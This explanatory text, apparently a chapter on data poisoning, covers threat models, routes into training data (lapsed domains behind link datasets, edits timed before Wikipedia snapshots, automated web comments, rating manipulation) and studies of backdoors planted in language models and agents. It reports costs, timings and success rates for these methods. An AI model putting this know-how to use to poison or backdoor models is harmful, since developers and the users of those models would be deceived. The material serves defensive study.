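The following table gives a threat model for each of two systems. The figures are invented.

| | Mail filter retrained daily | Language model trained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A spam group | A criminal who targets software companies |
| Goal | Get its advertisements delivered | Plant a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when a chosen phrase appears |
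| Knowledge | That user reports train the filter, but not its weights | That developers train on public web pages, but not which pages they keep |
| Access to training | 2,000 accounts, each able to report 20 messages a day under either label | Any page the attacker can publish or edit |
| Access after training | Can send any message and see whether it arrives | Must get the phrase into other people's requests |
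| Budget | A few thousand dollars a month | A few hundred pages and a year of waiting |
| Limit on changes | The reader must still see the offer | The pages must survive the developer's filtering |
| Feedback | The next day | When the developer releases the next model |
| Left out | Employees who can change the weights | Employees who can change the weights |

For the mail filter, the most useful defence against poisoning is to limit each account's influence, as Bursztein recommends. If the provider trains on a million reports a day, the group's 40,000 false reports make up 4% of them. Capping each account at one report a day would cut the false reports to 2,000, which is about 0.2% of the total if honest users rarely report more than one message a day. To get back to 40,000, the group would need 20 times as many accounts. It could buy them on the black market, but its costs would rise.

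Daily retraining gives the group quick feedback, but also lets the provider recover quickly. Bursztein suggests running each new filter and the old one on the same mail and comparing the results. The new filter should also pass a fixed test of known attacks and normal messages before it goes into use. If it fails, the provider can keep yesterday's filter and look for the bad reports. To resist evasion, the provider can limit how often a sender may probe the filter and delay or withhold detailed results.

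These measures do much less for the language model. A cap per account has no equivalent for web pages, because one person can publish on many sites. A fixed test will not reveal a backdoor unless it includes the trigger, and replacing the model may take months. A large training collection does not protect the model either. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the model's size. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so one that makes them write insecure code might need more documents. The developer has to concentrate on where the text comes from, on searching the data and the finished model for poison, and on checking the code that the model writes.

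A different attacker would change the priorities again. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make such models generally less useful. Ordinary filtering makes that difficult, and ordinary tests should reveal it if it works. A propagandist wants the model to repeat certain claims to everyone, without a trigger. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research on the pro-Russian Pravda network. Popular chatbots have listed the network's websites as sources. A chatbot may find such a site through a live web search, and cleaning the training data would not prevent that.

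### Signs of a useless threat model

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argued that defences built into learning algorithms had not substantially improved security in practice, because real deployments often violated their assumptions. Several warning signs are visible before anyone builds a defence:

- The attacker would gain nothing by succeeding. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) made this objection to some of the supposedly real-world attacks it reviewed. Academics had carried out others against real products, but it was unclear who else would want to.
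- An easier way to the same goal is missing. A face recognition system that resists invisible noise but accepts a man in a wig has been protected against the wrong person.
- The threat model covers the neural network but leaves out the rest of the system, such as the layers in front of it or the staff who review uncertain cases.
- A restriction that suited an experiment has become an assumption about real attackers. Nelson and colleagues deliberately assumed that the filter would always learn attack messages as spam. A provider that copied this assumption would overlook the false "not spam" reports that Gmail received.
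- The attacker can do anything. No defence could pass, so the threat model gives no help in choosing one.
- Nobody has revised it since the product changed. A threat model written before an assistant had a memory would not cover instructions that stay there after the user closes the page.

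## Tracing how outsiders can reach the training data

A criminal can publish any number of web pages to poison a language model, but only the pages that the developer trains on will have any effect. The developer can find out which outsiders can reach the model by working backwards from the files that the training program reads. For each source, the developer should ask who wrote the content, who selected or labelled it, who could have replaced it later, and when the developer's own copy became final. Outsiders have six main routes into the training data.

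| Route | Who can use it | What that person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | Some of the text that the crawler collects |
| Dataset in the form of a list of links | The current owner of any website on the list | The picture or text behind the link, but not the list |
| Editable encyclopedia | Anyone who can edit an article | The article's text, until another editor reverses the change |
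| User feedback | Anyone with an account | Prompts, and ratings of the answers |
| Bought labels | A contractor or one of its workers | Labels, example answers, or judgements of answers |
| Downloaded model | The publisher, or an intruder who replaces the file | The model's parameters, and sometimes code in the same file |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) separates pretraining data, which anyone on the web can reach, from the later stages, where an attacker needs access that ordinary web users lack. User feedback is an exception. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed that one ordinary user could change a model for everyone if its developer trained it on ratings. A language model's answers vary, so the user prompts it until it produces the desired falsehood, then votes for that answer and against the others. The researchers used this method to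 plant invented facts and false financial news, and to make the model more likely to write insecure code.

An outsider can poison purchased labels by taking a job with the contractor that supplies them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which planted a backdoor with 250 documents, warns that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply post-training data. In the attack described by *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), a dishonest worker writes harmful prompts and labels the more harmful of two answers as the harmless one. The worker cannot control the answers the model produces later in training, so the attack depends on the developer reusing the same prompts at that stage.

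A downloaded model can be dangerous because of the file itself as well as its training data. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of guidance from eight countries' security agencies, warns that some model files contain code that runs when a user loads them. Such code is ordinary malware and works without poisoned data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) dates the current version of the guidance to March 2026.

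### Links that change hands

For years, papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways an outsider with little money could do so.

The first attack affects datasets that consist of links. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses of pictures, each with a caption. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy law make it risky to share copies. The publisher therefore distributes the list, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. A user may do this years after the publisher looked at the pictures, and they may have changed by then. Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address.

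An attacker can change a website's pictures by taking over its domain name, which anyone can do once the owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues looked for lapsed domains in ten datasets and ranked them by the number of pictures per dollar. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of the 408 million pictures it lists. In the slides for the talk *Computer security in the age of large language models*, Carlini wrote, "I now own 0.01% of LAION."

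The attacker cannot edit the captions but can choose links whose captions already suit the attack. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, using only links from domains on sale for $1,000 in total, and trained a model on the result. The model mislabeled a chosen picture in 60% of trials, although the replaced pictures made up only 0.00025% of the data.

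An old list of links is a risk only if people still download from it, so the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned an error message instead of a picture. New lists were vulnerable too. Collecting the links for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and when it came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

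The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack. In one dataset, they found a single domain with both a new owner and new pictures, but it was showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M. NCSC-NZ states that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it does not name a victim.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a cryptographic hash of every picture, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches, and there is no practical way to make a different file with the same code. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still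 had no hashes.

Publishing hashes does not ensure that anyone checks them. Two older collections of face pictures already had hashes, but nearly all the popular download scripts ignored them. *Building security around ML* (Davis, 2024) describes a similar gap in ImageNet, a well-known picture collection whose creators published links without checksums. An acquaintance of Davis registers the old domains in those links as they become available, apparently with good intentions.

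### Edits timed before a snapshot

The second attack requires control of the content for only a few minutes. Wikipedia does not let developers crawl its live pages, so they train on the complete copies it publishes twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but any vandalism present when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. An attacker who knows when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

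The time is easy to predict. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, and its speed hardly changes from one snapshot to the next. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, also publishes each snapshot's starting time. The attacker can therefore estimate

time of copying = start of this snapshot + (time of copying last time − start of last snapshot)

If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 5:00, and the next begins at 2:00, the program should reach that article at about 7:00. Wikipedia does not publish exactly when it copied each article, but the researchers could narrow down the time by checking which edits were in the snapshot. After allowing for errors in their estimates, they concluded that an attacker could predict the copying time to within about an hour on average. About 32% of reversals take longer than that. They estimated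 that an attacker who chose the best time could get a malicious edit into 6.5% of English articles.

The researchers acknowledged that nobody is likely to poison that much of Wikipedia, because the site limits rapid editing and blocks offenders. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, repeats the 6.5% figure without this qualification. But the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker who cares about a few articles could keep trying. Many smaller Wikipedias are also easier targets. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. The researchers based all these figures on records of past edits because they thought it wrong to vandalise Wikipedia for an experiment.

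Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report a fix. In May 2025, the NSA guidance still described the snapshots as taken at known times.

Wikipedia now makes up a much smaller part of training data than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection. An attacker who changed 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would reach about 0.004% of the collection. In a very large collection, this could still be thousands of documents, more than the 250 that were enough for a backdoor. But most of the text comes from ordinary websites, where an attacker cannot predict which pages a developer will keep.

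### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how an attacker might reach those websites by automatically posting comments. They estimated the chance that a comment attempted on a random page would end up in the training data. For that to happen, the page must have a comment section, the comment must survive when software extracts the page's text, and the page must pass the developer's filters.

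For the first step they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in stored pages with invented questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the software that the makers of Dolma 3 had used. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. The filters were much stricter. Simple rules on matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a test for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality test passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters let through about 5.5%. The overall chance is therefore

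0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to try 250 / 0.0013 pages, or about 190,000.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | about 250 |

The other pages don't allow comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,500, which a program could easily do.

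The paper's introduction gives the chance as 0.15%, which does not match its own three figures. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since at 0.15% the attacker would need about 167,000 pages instead of 190,000. Graf and colleagues' comparison of 0.13% of Common Crawl with Wikipedia's smaller total share of Dolma 3 is more misleading, because 0.13% is the chance of success for each page tried. An attacker would poison that share of the archive only by trying every page in it.

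The first factor also overstates the attacker's chances, because it counts all pages with comments, including those where a stranger can't add one. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If the attacker can use only these, the number of pages to try rises to more than 800,000, which is still within the range of 100,000 to 1 million that the paper considers feasible.

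Graf and colleagues simulated the injection and posted nothing on real websites. They confirmed that automatic posting worked, but only on their own test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, set to allow anonymous comments. Real sites may have spam filters, and a moderator may delete a comment before a crawler arrives. The leading AI companies may also crawl and filter the web differently from the makers of Dolma 3. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that the attacker picks pages blindly. Someone who posted only on English pages would avoid most of the losses at the language test.

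Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived filtering, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, and a short comment changes a page very little. For the same reason, the filters are poor at catching a harmful comment on a good page.

Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training. In one test, 65.3% of plain claims that one company was better than another survived rephrasing, compared with only 1.2% of passages that paired a trigger with gibberish. Propaganda in ordinary prose would therefore get through much more easily than the 250-document backdoor, which used gibberish. The 190,000 pages would be far too few to plant that backdoor if the developer rephrased everything.

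Outsiders can also buy advertising space on thousands of websites at once, but this route failed because Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, without running the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive. Nearly all were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser so that the scripts would run. Most advertising slots now filled, but usually with a separate document inside a frame, which the browser keeps apart from the surrounding page. A small share put text on the page itself, but all the text the researchers inspected was either automatic suggestions from Google or stray code. This result covers only advertisements that outside networks place automatically. The researchers did not test sponsored articles that a website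 publishes as its own text.

### What each safeguard misses

A developer can defeat split-view poisoning by downloading the data once and training only on that copy, which later owners of the website cannot change. But the copy also preserves any poison that was there when the developer made it, as the Wikipedia attack shows. And a publisher who cannot legally share copies of the pictures can only give other developers the links.

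Hashes let those developers check that they have received what the publisher saw. The NSA guidance tells publishers to attach a hash to every item, and users to discard anything that does not match. This can mean losing much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a list of links to 3.3 million pictures, with what the same links returned in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, even though websites often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes it.

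The protection also depends on what the publisher hashes and when. One version of LAION-5B came with hashes of the links and captions, which cannot be used to detect a change to the picture. If a publisher hashes the pictures on the day of release, the hashes will match any picture that an attacker swapped in during the months of collection. NCSC-NZ warns that a hash verifies data only against its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. The NSA guidance points out that pages from a general web crawl have no trusted original to compare with.

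Delaying the use of new content gives people time to find bad edits. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make during that time. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also help, because attackers could no longer predict when a given article would be copied. Neither measure stops an edit that looks correct to human readers, and both work less well in languages with few editors. On most of the web, nobody checks for malicious changes, so a poisoned page could be just as harmful after a month's delay.

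A signed provenance record shows where each item came from and who has changed it. The NSA guidance recommends a signed database where people can add entries but cannot secretly alter old ones. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and the developer stops training if the database fails its certificate check. This protects against an intruder who tampers with stored data, but not against a dishonest contractor, who can put a valid signature on poisoned labels. Once someone discovers the fraud, the developer can use the record to find everything else the contractor supplied.

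Developers can also limit which sources they use and how much they rely on each. NCSC-NZ recommends reputable suppliers, but a reputable website may still publish strangers' comments. Graf and colleagues therefore suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, though this would discard some useful discussion. The NSA guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose accurate information that appears in only one place. For user feedback, developers could cap each account's ratings, as with reports of spam. A cap is less certain to help here, since Hillel and colleagues needed only one user.

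When a company downloads a finished model, someone else has already made most of these decisions. NCSC-NZ advises asking for an "AI bill of materials", a document that lists the model's components and sources of training data. It also recommends using file formats that cannot contain executable code and keeping a register of model versions that the company has tested and approved. The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that the supplier's data contains no *known* compromised material. A supplier could honestly sign one even if its model contained a backdoor that nobody had found. The guidance also calls the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor", and advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly.

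## Estimating what poisoned data does to a model

If 250 poisoned pages get past a developer's filters, they may give the model a backdoor or have no measurable effect. The outcome depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn and what it learns from the rest of its training.

### The attacker's problem and the learner's problem

Poisoning is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. Suppose D is the clean training data, P is the set of items that the attacker adds, and ℓ(θ, z) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on an item z. The learner solves the inner problem:

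θ(P) = the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(θ, z) over every item z in D and P

The attacker solves the outer one:

choose P, within the attacker's budget, to maximise A(θ(P))

Here A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's aim, for example by the share of a spammer's messages that get through. The attacker cannot set the parameters θ directly, so they have to find data that will lead an unmodified training program to the parameters they want.

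The simplest learner estimates a single number from a list of measurements by minimising the sum of the squared differences. The answer is the average. If 99 measurements are 0 and the attacker adds one of 100, the average moves from 0 to 1. In general, if a share r of the points lies d units away from the rest,

shift = r × d

so 1% of the points at a distance of 100 units moves the average by 1. An attacker who controls only 0.01% of the points can cause the same shift by placing them 10,000 units away. The poison rate alone therefore does not determine the damage, unless something limits d. A learner could cut every measurement down to at most 10 before averaging, and the 1% of poison would then move the average by only 0.1. But it would also misjudge honest data that contain real values above 10.

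An attacker can work out the best poison for an average by hand. For a neural network, calculating a poison's effect requires an entire training run, and an outsider knows neither the clean data nor the developer's settings. Most attackers in the studies below simply wrote many documents that taught the same thing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes a more calculated method from 2025, in which Bouaziz and colleagues used gradients to make a model learn responses to prompts that never appeared in its training data.

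### Three kinds of damage

General degradation attacks try to make the model do badly on ordinary inputs, for example by mislabeling training items. The 2008 dictionary attack on SpamBayes was an early case, and the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on flipped labels from 2012. The clean data contain correct answers for the same kinds of input, so training on them works against the poison.

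A targeted attack aims to make a model misclassify a few chosen inputs, and it can work even when the poisoned data is correctly labeled. In a 2008 attack, the attacker used spam that resembled a competitor's bid. Learning to classify that spam correctly shifted the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail, so the filter blocked the bid.

A backdoor must change the model's behavior when the trigger is present and leave it normal otherwise. In recent papers, researchers usually credit the idea of planting backdoors through poisoned data to 2017 work on image recognition by Chen and colleagues.

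### Why the number of poisoned items can matter more than their share

The backdoor in the toy spam filter, a made-up word that gets the prize message past the filter, shows the effect of a rare trigger. Suppose honest reports keep all the other weights unchanged. The message has a total of 2.5, and the made-up word starts with a weight of zero. Each time the spammer reports the message as legitimate, the made-up word's weight falls by half the message's score.

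| False reports | Weight of the made-up word | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.92 |
| 1 | −0.46 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −1.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 7 | −2.62 | −0.12 | 0.47 |

After seven reports the message gets through. Seven are enough whether the provider also trains on a thousand honest messages or a million, because only the spammer uses the word. To lower the weight of "prize" instead, the spammer would need more false reports as the number of honest ones grew.

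This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the number of poisoned items should matter most when the model learns about the trigger only from them, and their share should matter most when clean data contradict them.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the idea on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption the attacker needs far more poisoned samples for a large model than for a small one.

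The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power. This came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

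The backdoor made a model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers detected this using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably damaged.

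The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

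The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, was the least affected by 250 poisoned documents, although they made up the largest share of its training data. In the charts that Anthropic published with its summary of the study, its perplexity ended up about 240 higher, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the three larger models. With 500 documents the difference disappeared. In the same charts, the backdoor appeared quite suddenly. The 7-billion and 13-billion models began to respond after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed about 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents may have ended just before the larger models would have learned the backdoor.

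Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if the trigger appeared, raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. When they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

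### Where the rule is only approximate

In the toy filter, clean messages cannot affect the weight of the made-up word. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs, so training on clean text can also change how it responds to a trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison first and then trained on 100,000 clean examples, which reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. The rule works best when the poison is spread evenly through the data, which is also the most realistic arrangement because an outsider has little control over the order of the documents.

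The number of poisoned examples required also depends on the developer's settings. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a sixteenth of its highest value. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch, the group of examples used in one training step, made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. In one test with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, Pythia needed four batches, or about 4,100 examples, to learn the switch to German reliably, many more than 250.

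Even in fine-tuning, the amount of clean data had a slight effect. The researchers fitted formulas to their results, and these imply that a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number of poisoned examples required by about three to five. They caution that many other formulas would fit equally well.

The rule also depends on the trigger being rare. If an attacker chose a common phrase, the clean data would contain thousands of examples of it followed by normal text, and each would weaken the backdoor. The figure of 250 also applies to only one simple behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass a model's safety training or add flaws to code.

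### Whether poison survives post-training

Users rarely talk to a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor matters only if it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test this under realistic conditions, but they did try, on a small scale, to remove a backdoor that made models switch to German. They trained these models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. But these examples taught the models the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what the attacker planted cannot choose examples so precisely.

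Earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Attacks that caused gibberish, false beliefs or the leaking of text from the prompt all survived post-training. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. A backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests did not survive, perhaps because developers deliberately teach models to refuse such requests in post-training.

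In 2026 Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues extended the question to agents, which can act on a user's computer as well as write text. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent for command-line tasks, in three stages: example tasks with answers, human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks a program could check. The attack succeeded if the agent then issued a command the attacker had chosen.

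| Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Lowest and highest of three runs | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

The researchers count an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This gives much higher figures than a single try would. The tries are far from independent. If each try by the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an independent 10.9% chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed about 97% of the time, instead of 52%. Part of the gap comes from differences between the three runs, and the rest is probably because some requests set off the behaviour much more reliably than others.

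Post-training made the backdoor more effective. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its average success rate in 32 tries rose from 30.2% immediately after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, and later stages changed it very little. Hu and colleagues explain that a newly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Post-training taught the model that format without contradicting what it had learned from the poisoned data. General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

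These results are for the more effective of two triggers and the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the other trigger, success in 32 tries was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% for the three sizes. With the other way of writing the documents, it never exceeded 3.2% on average in the finished agents. An attacker who cannot test the result may easily choose the less effective trigger or way of writing.

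The agent backdoor also required many more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the data contained roughly 500,000 of them, judging by the counts that Hu and colleagues give for lower rates. In single runs with 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any model size. With 2,500 and the less effective trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command for 1.4% of the requests, again counting a request if any of 32 tries succeeded. The poisoned documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. The behaviour was also harder to plant, because it had to carry over to new requests and survive three stages of further training.

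Graf and colleagues, who also estimated how many poisoned comments reach the training data, found the opposite effect of model size. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data with small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the favoured company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows how much more often models trained at a poison rate of 0.1% did this than clean models of the same size.

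| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

All the models picked up the preference about equally well in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning. The figures for the two largest models are too small to rank them. The test used only 20 new statements for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

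Results at the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, give some support to the idea that the number of poisoned items matters. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so at a fixed rate the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the 65-million-parameter one. The larger model's preference shifted by 11.2 points after pretraining, compared with 3.0 for the smaller model. At 0.1%, even the smallest model had apparently been trained on enough poison to show the full effect.

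### How general quality falls as the poison rate rises

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text that has nothing to do with the attacker's aim. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design and amount of training, and calculated how much higher its perplexity was on clean text. They used higher poison rates than studies of backdoors do, because they were looking for overall damage. The results approximately followed a power law:

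relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × r^a

where r is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a is 1, doubling the poison doubles the damage. If a is 2, doubling the poison quadruples it.

The average shows why one might expect a to be 2. When poison moves the average by r × d, the mean squared error on the clean data rises by (r × d)². That error starts at its minimum, where a small shift raises it very little. Halder and colleagues proved that the same is generally true of any model whose loss changes smoothly around a well-defined minimum. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length.

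Their explanation resembles the learner that cuts down large measurements. Suppose it limits every value to at most τ. A higher limit preserves more of the rare but genuine extreme values, and also lets each poisoned point pull harder. If the error from lost clean values shrinks in proportion to τ^(−β), and the pull of the poison grows in proportion to r × τ^γ, the two are in balance when τ is proportional to r^(−1/(β + γ)). The damage is then proportional to

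r^(2β/(β + γ))

With β = 2 and γ = 1, for example, the exponent is 4/3. Halder and colleagues derived exponents of this kind exactly for a simplified model and confirmed them in simulations. They hypothesize that limited training time has a similar effect in a language model, because stopping early leaves the slowest-learned patterns only partly learned.

In comparisons at the end of the planned training, both C and a were higher for larger models. A larger model can therefore be more fragile than a smaller one at high poison rates and less fragile at low ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 10 and a = 1.5. At a poison rate of 4%, perplexity rises by 4% in the small model and 8% in the large one. At 0.1%, it rises by 0.1% in the small model and 0.03% in the large one.

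### Why the studies disagree about size

Researchers compared large and small models in different ways:

| Study | What stayed the same as models grew | What the researchers measured | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Number of poisoned documents | Gibberish after the trigger, before post-training | About equally vulnerable |
| Hu and colleagues | Number and share of poisoned documents | The attacker's command, after post-training | More vulnerable |
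| Graf and colleagues | Share of poisoned text | Preference for a company, after fine-tuning | Lost more of the effect |
| Halder and colleagues | Share of poisoned text | Perplexity on clean text | Depends on the poison rate |

If the poisoned share of the training data stays the same while larger models get more text, the larger models also get more poisoned items, and they may seem more vulnerable only for that reason. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main runs by training every model on the same 100 billion tokens. But the smallest model then got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25, so the larger models had less training for their size.

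Some additional runs by Hu and colleagues weaken their conclusion about model size. In these runs, larger models were again trained on more text, but the number of poisoned documents stayed at 50,000. With the less effective trigger, the success rates in 32 tries were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The researchers trained only one model of each size this way, and results in the main experiment varied widely between runs, so these figures do not show a trend in either direction.

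The planted behaviours also differ in how much clean data counteracts them. Ordinary web pages contain a lot about Boeing and Airbus, and fine-tuning on normal conversations may bring a model back towards the view found in most of those pages. Clean data contains nothing about an arbitrary link between a trigger and a command. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain such rare associations better through post-training. A larger model could therefore be better both at remembering an isolated rule and at dropping a weakly supported opinion, although nobody has tested both behaviours in the same models.

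Older results were just as mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of language models. A model with 3 billion parameters made the attacker's chosen error more than twice as often as one with 770 million. Larger models were also easier to poison when all the labels looked correct. But the review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that larger models in the same study were better than small ones at resisting a backdoor meant to work on every task, and calls the evidence limited and somewhat conflicting. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible in most of the model families they tested, but Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend.

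### What remains unknown about frontier models

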